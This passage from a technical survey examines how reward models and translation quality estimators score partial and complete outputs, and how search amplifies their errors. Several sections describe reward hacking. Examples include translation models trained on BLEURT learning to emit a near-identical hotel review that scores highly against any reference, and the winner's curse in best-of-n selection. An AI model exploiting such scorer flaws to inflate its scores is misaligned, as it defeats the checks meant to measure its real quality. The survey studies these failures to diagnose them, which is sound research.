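### How reward models score prefixes in practice

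The most favourable evidence comes from Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Blockwise Search*. They used one generator to answer 50 prompts and one reward model to score the replies after every 32-token block. The correlation between the partial score and the final score was 0.51 after the first block and 0.97 after the third.

These scores are clearly not arbitrary. But a high correlation after three blocks is unsurprising, because replies had at most 128 tokens and those blocks therefore contain at least three quarters of the text. The correlation is also with the reward model's own final score, not with true quality. If the calculation pooled all 50 prompts, part of the correlation may come from differences between prompts. For example, a reward model could score every reply to a harmless question highly from start to finish, which would raise the correlation without helping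 a decoder choose between two replies to the same question.

Tests that compare two replies to the same prompt are less encouraging. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained seven ordinary reward models of different sizes and measured how often they scored the preferred reply higher. They did so 84% to 94% of the time when given the complete replies, but only 48% to 60% of the time when given the first half of each, where guessing would give 50%.

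Rashid and colleagues asked two people to choose the more promising summary from each of several pairs, some complete and some cut short. A full-text reward model agreed with them on 80% of the complete pairs but on only 43% to 50% of the shortened ones. Each length had only about ten pairs, so the result is weak evidence on its own.

Two half-finished replies can be equally promising and differ only in what comes later, so accuracy close to chance does not always mean that the scorer is bad. This is probably common in the first few words. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *From Outcomes to Processes* that reward models ranked the first five tokens of the preferred reply higher in 57% of pairs, and the first 50 tokens in 60%. They also used large language models in place of people to judge which prefix was better, and the reward models' rankings matched those judgements more than 65%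 of the time at every length. The prefix scores therefore matched opinions of the words already written better than they matched the eventual result, which is closer to judging the text so far than to forecasting how it will end.

### Passing the label of the full text to its prefixes

The simplest remedy is to train on prefixes as well as complete texts. Rashid and colleagues cut both texts of a preference pair to the same length and treat the prefix of the preferred text as preferred. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the difference between two prefix scores determines the probability, in the training data, that a completion of one prefix beats a completion of the other. The scores are therefore a kind of average over the completions in the dataset, not the generator's own.

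They tested this on English–German translation, using translators' corrections as the preferred texts. Ordinary greedy decoding scored 31.7 BLEU. Guidance from a full-text reward model lowered the score to 29.4, and guidance from the prefix-trained model raised it to 33.2. We would expect this order from the theorem, but the reported error margins of about 3.5 points overlap.

Corrections may be unusually suitable data for this method. A corrected translation is identical to the original up to the first change, so the two prefixes have the same score until then and contribute nothing to training. After the change, one prefix contains something the translator considered wrong, so the label it inherits is close to a label for whether the prefix already contains an error. But when two replies are written independently, the opening of the worse one may be good.

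The method's weakness is that a prefix's score depends on which completions happen to be in the dataset. In 2025 Rashid and colleagues gave a counterexample to their own earlier approach. Suppose the best reply and two bad replies start with the same words, and a mediocre reply starts differently. In the dataset's three comparisons, the best reply beats the mediocre one, and the mediocre one beats each of the bad ones. The opening of the best reply therefore loses two of the three comparisons, so training gives it the lower score.

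### Training for the best completion

The 2025 method avoids this by requiring each prefix to have the same value as its best one-token extension:

$$V(y_{1:i}) = \max_{y_{i+1}} V(y_{1:i+1})$$

Applying the rule repeatedly, up to the end of the text, makes the value of a prefix equal to the score of its best completion. Training alternates between the usual loss on complete texts and a penalty for breaking this rule. The one-call scorer makes this practical because it computes the values of all possible next tokens at once. Rashid and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, no prefix scores higher than one that can still lead to the best text.

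They compared several prefix scorers on summarisation and dialogue. A separate reward model measured the results, and higher is better:

| What the prefix scorer learns from | Summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.98 | 1.18 |
| Complete texts only | 1.46 | 1.41 |
| Labels inherited from complete texts | 1.56 | 1.63 |
| Average reward of the generator's completions | 1.15 | 1.24 |
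| Best extension | 2.05 | 1.80 |

The standard errors are between 0.12 and 0.19, so the advantage of the best extension is clear for summaries but not for dialogue. The best-extension scorer also has a different architecture from the others, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training target. Inherited labels barely improved on complete texts here, by 0.10 for summaries, while the corresponding gain was 0.79 in the 2024 experiments, which used a different generator.

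Taking a maximum causes a problem that the proof avoids by assuming unlimited data. A real scorer makes errors, and the maximum tends to select tokens whose values the scorer overestimates. If 100 next tokens are equally good and their estimated values have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate is on average 0.25 too high. The rule then passes this excess to the prefix before it. Some of those tokens may also be ones the generator would never write.

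### Training for the average completion

Nikulkov trains every intermediate output to predict the final score. The method adds two penalties to the ordinary loss. One is the squared difference between each intermediate score and the final score, and the other is the squared difference between each score and the next. Squared error leads to an average because, for a prefix score *f* and a final score *R*,

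$$E[(R-f)^2 \mid p] = \mathrm{Var}(R \mid p) + \big(E[R \mid p] - f\big)^2$$

Only the second term depends on *f*, and it is smallest when *f* is the expected final score. During training, the penalties change only the earlier score in each pair, so they do not directly move the final score towards earlier scores, which are based on less of the text.

| Base model | Halfway, ordinary training | Halfway, with penalties | Complete, ordinary training | Complete, with penalties |
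|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 48.0% | 63.5% | 83.9% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 52.3% | 57.6% | 86.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.0% | 74.3% | 90.3% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.1% | 88.9% | 93.5% | 93.6% |

Each figure is the share of pairs in which the preferred reply scored higher. The large models improved most, and accuracy on complete replies hardly changed. The first halves therefore contained a lot of information that ordinary training had not taught the models to use. But the strength of the penalties matters. When Nikulkov used only the first penalty and made it 100 times stronger, accuracy on complete replies fell from 92.7% to 72.8%.

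An accuracy of 88.9% on the first half of each reply does not mean that a decoder using the scores would choose correctly that often. The two replies in a preference pair can differ in style, length or author, and the first half may be enough to reveal these differences. A decoder compares continuations from one generator, which are much more alike. The expected final score also depends on which generator finishes the text, and the scoring model learned from the completions in its training data.

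Nikulkov also found that the partial scores are only approximately expectations of the final score. If they were true expectations, the remaining error would be unrelated to the current score, but high partial scores tended to underestimate the final score.

### Adapting a full-text reward model

Xie and colleagues filter the inherited labels. A second reward model, trained on complete texts, scores both prefixes in each pair. If its ranking contradicts the inherited label, they discard the pair. Otherwise they divide the pair's weight by the entropy of the second model's preference, which gives more weight to confident preferences. A pair with a score difference of 4 then counts about six times as much as a pair with a difference of 1.

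The aim is what they call score consistency, meaning that if one complete text scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes should score at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. They prove that a scorer with this property can guide a decoder to the highest-scoring text. But the property is demanding. In the earlier example, prefix A can finish at 0.9, above both of prefix B's results, so A must score at least as high as B. A can also finish at 0.3, below both, so B must score at least as high as A. The two scores must therefore be equal, which leaves the decoder no basis for choosing between them.

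Perfect consistency is therefore the wrong goal when the ranges of two prefixes' completions overlap in this way. The overlap also helps to explain why training improved the measure so little. After training, the reward models ranked the preferred reply's prefix higher in just over 55% of pairs at five tokens and in up to 64.7% at 50 tokens.

The adapted models were still more useful for steering. A one-billion-parameter generator solved 54.0% of school mathematics problems without guidance. Adding a full-text reward model's score at every token lowered this to 45.5%, while using the adapted model's score gave 52.5%. When the decoder scored longer chunks instead, accuracy was 57.5% with the full-text model and 61.0% with the adapted one. Switching from tokens to chunks helped more than adapting the reward model.

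### Estimating how reliable the score is

A common way to label a prefix with its average result is to let a generator finish it several times and count the successes. The dataset that Li and colleagues use has 16 completions for each prefix of a solution to a mathematics problem with images. If the true chance of success is 50%, the observed share will typically be off by 12.5 percentage points, since

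$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{16}} = 0.125$$

Ordinary training treats the observed share as exact. Li and colleagues instead train their model to predict a distribution over the chance of success, with a mean *μ* and a concentration *κ* that is higher when the model is more certain. The uncertainty of a score is then

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\kappa+1}}$$

Two prefixes can both have a mean of 0.7 but differ in uncertainty, which is 0.20 at a concentration of 4 and 0.06 at a concentration of 50. A system can subtract a penalty for uncertainty before it compares the prefixes.

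This raised accuracy by 1.3 to 3.4 percentage points over ordinary training when the models chose among 16 finished solutions, averaged over four test sets. The models' ability to find wrong steps hardly changed, and the model with the largest gain in choosing solutions became slightly worse at finding errors, with an F1 of 60.97 instead of 61.54. So far, these results support the distinction between forecasting success and detecting errors.

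Li and colleagues also used the uncertainty to allocate computation. Their system stops when one solution is reliably ahead. Otherwise it takes a competing solution, keeps the part before the first doubtful step, and generates new continuations from there. Compared with always generating 16 full solutions, this method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens and was slightly more accurate.

Translation has no single correct final answer, so a developer can't label a prefix by counting how many of its completions are correct. The developer could instead complete each prefix 16 times and score the results with a metric or a quality estimator, but the labels would then contain that scorer's errors as well as sampling noise. More completions would reduce the noise but not the scorer's errors.

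### Why systems score in blocks

Some positions in a text are bad places to judge it. One is the middle of a word, as in Koneru and colleagues' example of "pla", which could still become "play" or "played". The same problem occurs in the middle of a clause. The German for "I lost the book" is *Ich habe das Buch verloren*, and the German for "I read the book" can be *Ich habe das Buch gelesen*. The first four words are the same, so no scorer can tell the right translation from the wrong one until the participle is generated.

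Nikulkov shows how a score changes within a clause. For the question "What is the capital of Italy?", the reply "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" loses points after "Rome" and regains some once the nickname proves correct. The temporary drop is reasonable, because the clause could have ended with a false statement. But a decoder that compared this reply mid-clause with one that had just completed a correct statement would be penalising it for an error it might not make. The reply "It is Rome" also scores lower at first and rises sharply only at the last word.

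Scoring in blocks reduces the number of such comparisons. The generator writes several candidate blocks, the scorer rates each one together with the text before it, and the decoder keeps the best. Quamar and colleagues use blocks of 32 tokens for most tasks and 64 for mathematics, where 32 were often too few for a whole step of reasoning. A fixed-length block can still end mid-clause, so Li and colleagues score at the ends of steps instead.

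Longer blocks make good candidates harder to find. In the earlier example of a paragraph with ten independent wording choices, a generator that gets each choice right half the time needs on average 1,024 attempts at the whole paragraph if the system scores only at the end, but only 20 attempts at single choices if it scores after each one. If the block is the whole text, the method becomes best-of-n.

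Even an unreliable early score can be worth using. If scores are normally distributed and Quamar and colleagues' correlation of 0.51 also holds among candidates for the same prompt, choosing the highest-scoring of 30 first blocks raises the expected final score by about one standard deviation (0.51 × 2.04). The first block also offers the widest spread of scores to choose from. In their data, the variance of the candidates' scores fell by almost half from the first block to the second, and had fallen by more than three quarters by the fourth.

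Quamar and colleagues therefore generated more candidates for the early blocks and fewer for the later ones, keeping the total the same. On mathematics problems with Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4.1 preferred the guided solution to the unguided one in 77% of cases on average. This fell to 75% with equal numbers of candidates for every block, and to 65% with most candidates in the later blocks. The pattern held for most of the eight generators they tested, but for Pythia 6.9B, the weakest in mathematics, all three schedules gave about the same result.

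## Which bad outputs receive high scores

An estimator can give a bad translation a high score because its input lacks the words that would reveal the error, or because it has those words but has not learned how much the error matters. A longer context helps only in the first case.

### Errors outside the context

Suppose an estimator can use only the source sentence, the word it is scoring and the four output words before it, as under Logacheva's limits. The examples in this part are invented, and the blind spots they illustrate are deduced from this design rather than measured.

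Estimators can miss agreement errors between distant words. For example, a system might translate "The results of the second clinical trial surprised the doctors" as *Les résultats du deuxième essai clinique a surpris les médecins*. The verb should be the plural *ont*, but *a* looks correct judging by the four words before it, *du deuxième essai clinique*, which contain a singular noun. The English verb "surprised" doesn't help, because it is the same in the singular and the plural. An estimator that analysed the whole source sentence could still work out that the subject is plural.

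Comparing each word with the source doesn't reveal inconsistent terms. If a German agreement uses *Vertrag* twice, a system might write "The contract runs for two years, but either party may end the treaty early." Both "contract" and "treaty" are possible translations of *Vertrag*, and "contract" is too far back for the estimator to detect the change. An estimator that scores one sentence at a time has the same problem whenever the two terms are in different sentences, even if it can use all of each sentence.

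An estimator that sees only the last few words can also miss repetition. In "the council approved the new budget and the council approved the new budget", every stretch of five words is ordinary English. Phrase-based decoders seldom produce this because they translate each source word only once. Neural generators don't track which source words they have translated and can repeat themselves, but their estimators can usually use the whole prefix. The risk is greatest when a neural decoder merges hypotheses that end in the same few words and the estimator is restricted to those words too.

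Omissions are difficult for any estimator that scores prefixes, even one with unlimited memory. Suppose the source is "Take two tablets a day, but never with alcohol" and the decoder has written *Nehmen Sie zwei Tabletten pro Tag*. The warning may still come, so the prefix contains no error. The omission becomes certain only when the decoder ends the sentence, so the whole penalty falls on the final token. If the decoder averages token scores, as in Koneru and colleagues' beam search, a penalty of 3 on the last of 20 tokens lowers the average by only 0.15. A scorer that predicts the quality of the finished translation could lower its score earlier, but only if it has learned that the generator often stops at this point.

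Estimators that score finished translations detect omissions well. *ACES* (Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou, 2022) introduced a challenge set, a collection of test cases designed to expose weaknesses, that pairs correct translations with incorrect ones across 68 phenomena. An estimator gets 1 if it always scores the correct translation higher and −1 if it never does. In a later round of tests, reported in *ACES* (2023), CometKiwi got 0.918 on omissions, which means it ranked the correct translation higher in about 96% of cases. The difficulty with omissions therefore comes from scoring prefixes, not from a general weakness of learned estimators. CometKiwi was less reliable on additions, where it got 0.536, or about 77% of cases.

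### Wrong numbers and names

Even a metric that has the source, the whole translation and a reference can give too little weight to a serious error. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found this in COMET by using it to choose translations. For about 1,000 sentences in each direction between English and German, they sampled 100 translations per sentence, scored each translation with COMET using the other samples as references, and kept the one with the highest average score.

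In one example, the source text is about a musician who left his band in 1970. COMET selected a translation with the year 1980, whereas chrF++, which counts matching characters and words, selected one with the correct year. Amrhein and Sennrich then checked all the numbers in the selected translations. About 4.5% were wrong with BLEU or chrF++, compared with 7.2% with the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% with a 2021 version trained on MQM annotations.

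To find out why, they made small changes to correct translations and measured how much the 2020 version lowered its score:

| Change | Number | Name | Ordinary noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing one digit or letter, German–English | 0.024 | 0.056 | 0.270 |
| Replacing the whole item, German–English | 0.064 | 0.122 | 0.320 |
| Replacing one digit or letter, English–German | 0.011 | 0.064 | 0.180 |
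| Replacing the whole item, English–German | 0.040 | 0.103 | 0.347 |

The single-character changes are not quite comparable, since a wrong letter usually turns a noun into a non-word while a wrong digit gives another valid number. But replacing a whole number also lowered the score much less than replacing a whole noun. The difference remained when Amrhein and Sennrich used human references instead of samples.

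COMET lowered its score for wrong numbers, but by too little. Two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, about three times the average loss for a wrong number (0.037). A translation with the wrong year can therefore score highest because COMET slightly prefers its wording. This also explains why an earlier WMT test did not reveal the problem, since COMET mostly scored a correct human translation above one with swapped numbers. That test measured whether an error lowers the score, but when a system chooses among varied candidates, the size of the drop also matters.

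Amrhein and Sennrich tried to correct the weakness by retraining COMET with about 61,000 examples of wrong numbers and names, roughly 10% of the training data. With the largest penalty they tried, the F1 score for matching numbers between the source and the selected translations rose from 90.3 to 92.7 for German–English and from 89.1 to 90.2 for English–German. Ordinary beam search, without COMET, reached about 96 in both directions.

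These figures are for COMET versions from 2020 and 2021. In the 2023 tests, CometKiwi, from 2022, scored 0.614 on mistranslations, compared with 0.402 for the 2022 version of COMET. That category is too broad to show whether errors in numbers and names still lower the score too little.

### Translations that score well against any reference

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models to raise the scores of different metrics and found a more extreme failure. When they used BLEURT for English–German, the BLEURT score rose by 15% while BLEU fell to zero. The model had learned to write nearly the same German text for many unrelated sentences. The text praises a hotel's location and staff twice and includes the nonsense word *hilfehilfsbereit*. Two almost identical versions of it made up 1,075 of the model's 3,003 test-set outputs.

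Because BLEURT does not use the source, these translations are "universal", meaning they score highly against any reference. The hotel text scored 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.83 against "May the sunshine always be with you."

Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation model's training data, which made such sentences easy for it to produce. They suggest that BLEURT does not penalise them because its own training data came partly from the same material. BARTScore, which scores text by the probability a language model assigns to it, gave high scores to outputs that repeated "Mallorca!" over and over.

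Training on COMET lowered BLEU by 15% for English–German but did not produce universal translations. Training on BLEURT for translation into English did not produce them either.

The evidence on later metrics is mixed. Knowles, Larkin and Lo (2025), in *MSLC25*, test metrics on poor translations and unusual cases. In earlier years they had noticed that some metrics gave exactly the same score to many different outputs, which they compared to universal translations, but they found no such pattern in the 2025 metrics. This is only mildly reassuring, because Yan and colleagues' universal translations appeared only when training pushed a generator towards high scores. *Mending the Holes* (2026) documents various bad translations that MetricX scores too highly, and reports that these lead to reward hacking in reinforcement learning. This type of failure therefore persists, although the hotel text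 itself may be peculiar to one older metric.

### Length bias in current estimators

Logacheva summed word scores. Current estimators instead give one score to the whole text, but that score can still depend on the text's length. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured this dependence in two ways.

One study used professional translations from English into ten languages and treated them as free of errors. It scored the first segment of each document, then the first two together, and so on up to five. In every language, all six estimators gave lower scores to five segments than to one. On a scale of 0 to 100, where a minor error lowers the score by 4 points, the drop was 4.0 to 8.0 points for MetricX-24 and 1.5 to 5.6 for CometKiwi. Estimators based on large language models had the same bias against longer text, with drops of 1.8 to 8.6 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.4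 to 13.5 for Qwen3-8B.

Zhang and colleagues trace the bias in MetricX-24 to its training data, where long translations without errors are rare. The bias could arise because MQM adds up the errors in a text, so longer texts usually score worse. If an estimator cannot reliably detect whether a segment is free of errors, it is most accurate on average when it deducts a little for every segment. This is reasonable for typical machine translations but wrongly lowers the scores of perfect ones. A deduction of one to two points per segment, a quarter to a half of the penalty for a minor error, would produce the drop of 4 to 8 points over four extra segments.

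This bias should matter less when a system chooses among translations of the same source, since they all cover the same amount of text, than when a developer uses scores to select training data from texts of different lengths.

In the other experiment, which is closer to steering, Zhang and colleagues had a language model write shorter and longer versions of the same translation. They kept 1,759 pairs in which two professional annotators judged both versions equally good. An estimator with no length bias would score the shorter version higher half the time.

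| Estimator | Shorter version scored higher, from English | Shorter version scored higher, into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.4% | 51.9% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |
| xCOMET-XL | 52.4% | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9% | 48.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.6% | 42.2% |

Ties count as half. With roughly 900 pairs in each direction, chance can easily move a figure by two or three percentage points, so only the largest deviations are clear. CometKiwi favours shorter translations into English, MetricX-24 favours shorter ones from English, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favours longer ones in both directions. Replacing a trained estimator with a large language model can therefore reverse the bias instead of removing it.

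Larger versions of MetricX-24 were no less biased, but training MetricX to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplying the prediction by the length, reduced the penalty for passages of more than three segments.

### Challenge sets from 2025

Lavie and colleagues' new challenge sets include CoDrift, which contains translations that start faithfully and then continue with fluent but irrelevant text. CometKiwi and MetricX often score these highly, which is consistent with CometKiwi doing worse on additions than on omissions. This error is worrying for left-to-right generation because a generator can keep writing plausible sentences after it has finished translating the source.

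GAMBIT+ tests quality estimators for gender bias. Its source texts mention an occupation without giving the person's gender, and each has a masculine and a feminine translation that are otherwise the same. Every estimator in the analysis gave significantly different scores to the two versions. The average normalised gap was below 4% for some estimators and above 100% for UvA-MT, which is based on the language model Gemma 3. Most estimators favoured masculine translations overall but often favoured feminine ones for jobs such as nursing and cleaning. If two candidates differ only in gender, a system that always picks the higher score will choose the one the estimator favours, however small the gap.

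Knowles and colleagues tested metrics on Japanese–Chinese translations from a system early in its training, and most of the output was repetitive nonsense. UvA-MT, which uses the average probability that Gemma assigns to each token, scored these translations about as highly as translations from good systems. Repeated text is easy to predict, which may explain the high scores. CometKiwi and MetricX-25 also ranked the worst systems poorly.

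Another test compared translations entirely in English, the wrong language, with translations that mixed English and Chinese. CometKiwi and UvA-MT scored the English version higher in 17 of 18 cases, and MetricX-25 did so in 16. Neither version is an acceptable Chinese translation, though it is debatable which is worse. The failure was clearer in the 2023 ACES tests, where CometKiwi got −0.307 on translations in the wrong language, meaning it scored the correct translation higher in only about 35% of cases. CometKiwi's input does not include the intended language, so it can give a high score to a text that has the right meaning in the wrong language. Training a generator on these scores can make such outputs more common.

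Some estimators even failed on empty translations. mr7.2.1, which is based on a larger version of Gemma 3, gave most of them very low scores, but it scored some empty translations of whole segments in the top half of its range. It correctly gave its lowest score to every text that had no source.

### Why high correlation does not rule out these errors

Researchers usually judge estimators by how well their scores correlate with human ratings of ordinary outputs. Knowles and colleagues note that WMT typically tests new metrics only on high-quality systems. An error that those systems rarely make has little effect on the correlation.

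Rare bad outputs with high scores can have little effect on the correlation between an estimator's scores and quality. In a hypothetical example, suppose output quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the score is the quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is then 0.894. If one output in 10,000 instead has a quality of −3 but a score of 6, the correlation falls only to 0.891. A test set of 1,000 outputs has a 90% chance of containing none of these bad outputs, but a system that picked the highest-scoring of 10,000 outputs would return one of them 63% of the time.

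The retraining experiments confirm that correlation can miss differences between estimators. When Amrhein and Sennrich made COMET more sensitive to numbers and names, its average correlation with human ratings of translation systems changed by no more than 0.006. Zhang and colleagues reduced MetricX's length bias, but its results on standard WMT measures stayed within 1.5 points of the original. In both cases, a developer who looked only at the benchmark would have had little reason to choose the better estimator.

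Correlation can also change once a metric has helped to choose the outputs. In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) used COMET to select English–Chinese translations from 20 candidates. Translations whose chrF score stayed the same gained almost two COMET points on average. Switching to a larger translation model instead did not produce this gain. They found a similar distortion when comparing COMET with human scores. A correlation measured before selection is therefore not enough to judge how reliable the scores are afterwards.

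In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) used a single metric to select translations from 128 candidates. Automatic scores improved, but professional raters did not judge the selected translations better than those from greedy decoding. Kovacs et al. suggest that the metrics may favour fluent but inaccurate translations.

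## How searching for high scores finds the estimator's errors

Picking the highest-scoring candidate favours both good outputs and outputs that the estimator overrates. The chosen candidate's score is therefore too high on average, even if the estimator's errors cancel out over all outputs. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls this the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value tends to win and overpay.

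### The winner's score and its quality

Suppose the quality of a generator's outputs has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimator adds an independent error that also has a standard deviation of 1. Both are normally distributed. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 25 standard normal values is 1.965 on average, so the best of 25 outputs has an expected score of 1.965 × √2 = 2.78. Its expected quality follows from the share of the variance that comes from quality:

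$$E[\text{quality} \mid \text{score} = s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_e^2}\, s = \frac{s}{2}$$

That gives 1.39, so half of the winner's score is error. Selection still helps a lot, because a random output has an expected quality of 0. With 1,000 candidates, the expected quality rises to 2.29 and the expected score to 4.58.

Now suppose that one output in 1,000 has a fault that the estimator rewards, so it scores 10 although its quality is −3. The search will almost always select such an output if it is among the candidates.

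| Candidates | Chance of a faulty output | Expected score | Expected quality | Expected quality without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 2.96 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 60 | 5.8% | 3.67 | 1.37 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.16 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 8.01 | −1.05 | 2.29 |

Quality peaks at about 60 candidates, but the score keeps rising. The estimator is equally accurate on the other 999 outputs in both cases, so its typical error does not determine whether quality falls.

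### Why the highest scores matter most

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, make this precise. Let *Q(u)* be the expected quality of outputs whose score is at percentile *u*, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The expected quality of the best of *n* is

$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The factor $n u^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the winner's percentile, since an output at percentile *u* wins only if the other *n* − 1 score lower. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. Quality can fall as *n* grows only if *Q* decreases somewhere, and a decrease only within the top thousandth of scores has little effect until *n* approaches 1,000.

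Whether *Q* starts to fall depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If two outputs both score 10 but have qualities of 1 and 0, the estimator has overestimated the first by 9 and the second by 10. The table compares the probabilities of those two errors under three distributions with a scale of 1, then repeats the comparison for a score of 100.

| Distribution of errors | How much likelier the smaller error is, at a score of 10 | At a score of 100 | Quality as *n* grows |
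|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 13,000 times | More than 10⁴³ times | Approaches the best possible |
| Laplace | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | Levels off above the average |
| Student's *t*, 3 degrees of freedom | 1.5 times | 1.04 times | Eventually returns to the average |

An extreme score is strong evidence of quality if the estimator's errors are normally distributed, but if they follow the heavy-tailed *t* distribution, huge errors are common enough that an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality, and best-of-n ends up no better than a random choice. These results from Gui and colleagues assume that quality has upper and lower limits and that errors do not depend on it. If errors vary more for bad outputs, those outputs get most of the extreme scores, and even normal errors can make selection worse than chance. This seems a realistic worry for quality estimators, because their training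 data contain few examples of strange translations.

Such declines were uncommon when Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with 32 answers per question. The top-scoring eighth of answers was less accurate than average in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. One of those reward models did best when choosing between two answers and had lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. Three others made the results worse even when choosing between two answers, and had lost between 7.6 and 17.1 points by 32. But testing 32 answers per question cannot reveal a fault that affects one answer in 1,000.

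Gui and colleagues also tested the effect of removing context from a reward model that scored up to 256 candidate answers to each mathematics problem. When the model received the problem along with the answers, accuracy did not decline significantly as the number of candidates grew. When it received only the answers, accuracy peaked at four candidates and fell by six points by 256. The change of format may have caused much of this drop, because accuracy did not fall significantly when they masked the problem but kept the usual conversation format.

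### How often quality can change direction

Khalaf and colleagues proved a theorem about the shape of the curve. It covers any selection method with a strength *θ*, such as the number of candidates, that satisfies two assumptions. Increasing *θ* must shift probability towards higher scores throughout the range, and the derivative of the log-density with respect to *θ* must increase with the score. Best-of-n satisfies both, since the ratio of its densities for *n*₂ > *n*₁ is proportional to $u^{n_2-n_1}$ and the derivative is 1/*n* + ln *u*. The theorem concludes that, for any bounded and non-negative true quality, expected quality either moves in one direction only or has exactly one turning point. Four patterns follow:

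| Pattern | True quality at the lowest scores | True quality at the highest scores | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with the score | Rises with the score | Quality rises |
| Reward hacking | Rises | Falls | Quality rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls | Rises | Quality falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls | Falls | Quality falls |

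The theorem is too broad as stated. Suppose outputs have a quality of 0 in the lower half of the scores, 1 from the 50th to the 90th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th, and 1 above that. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

$$V_n = (0.9^n - 0.5^n) + (1 - 0.999^n)$$

It rises to 0.61 at three candidates, falls to 0.05 at about 45, and is back up to 0.63 at 1,000, so it has two turning points. The proof applies a result about fixed functions to a function that changes with *θ*. Gui and colleagues prove a version that avoids this problem, in which *V* has at most as many turning points as *Q*. The four patterns therefore cover every case only when *Q* has at most one turning point. A developer who sees quality fall after 10 candidates can't be certain that it will keep falling.

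### Selecting once or at every step

Selection during the search repeats the same process many times in one output. KL divergence gives a rough measure of the difference. For best-of-n with no tied scores, the winner's percentile has the density $n u^{n-1}$ instead of the uniform density of 1, which gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n + (n-1)\,E[\ln u] = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

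because the average of ln *u* for the winner is −1/*n*. Researchers long used this formula as an exact value, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is only an upper bound. If a generator has just two possible outputs, each with probability one half, the divergence can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. The bound is close when the generator is unlikely to produce the same output twice.

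For best-of-25 it is ln 25 − 24/25, or 2.26 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Now suppose that a system samples five candidates for each token, keeps the one with the highest score, and does this for 30 tokens. The divergence of the whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each step, so

$$\mathrm{KL} \le 30\left(\ln 5 - \frac{4}{5}\right) = 24.3 \text{ nats}$$

Choosing token by token takes 150 sampled tokens, compared with 750 for 25 complete outputs of the same length, yet its bound of 24.3 is more than ten times as large. Best-of-n would need about 95 billion complete outputs to reach the same bound.

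The true figure will usually be much lower. If the generator gives one token a probability of 0.99 and the scorer rates the only alternative higher, best-of-5 moves the distribution by 0.04 nats at that step, not 0.81. Real decoders also combine the estimator's score with the generator's own. In Koneru and colleagues' beam search, a token to which the generator gives a low probability needs a much better quality score to be selected. The calculation illustrates how far repeated selection can move the output distribution, but it does not predict whether the outputs will get worse. If no scores are tied, best-of-25 moves the distribution by 2.26 nats whether the estimator is perfect or useless.

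Scoring in blocks lies between the two. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) reports upper bounds on divergence for a system that chooses among candidate blocks of 16 tokens. Increasing the number of candidates per block from two to 16 raised the bound from 2.9 to 27.7 nats, and the reward on the worst of the system's several objectives from 0.68 to 1.27. Beirami and colleagues note that choosing block by block generally achieves a similar balance between reward and divergence with a tenth as many candidates, so high divergence per candidate also indicates efficiency.

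### What happens when guided search gets more computation

Most measurements of this kind come from mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used a beam search over solution steps, guided either by a scorer that predicts the chance of success or by one that checks each step. They compared this with having the generator write the same number of complete solutions without guidance.

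The table shows how much guidance changed coverage, the percentage of problems for which at least one of the final solutions was correct. The generator is DeepSeekMath 7B, and the problems come from the easiest and hardest levels of the MATH test set.

| Scorer and problems | One solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts success, easiest | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Predicts success, hardest | +7.0 | −23.9 |
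| Checks steps, easiest | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Checks steps, hardest | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Guiding the search with a scorer helped when the system could produce only one solution and hurt when it could produce 32. To find out why, Yu and colleagues had the generator complete each partial solution several times. In 77% to 89% of failed searches guided by the scorer that predicts success, the search had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer. These figures may slightly overstate the scorer's mistakes, because a bad partial solution can reach the right answer by luck.

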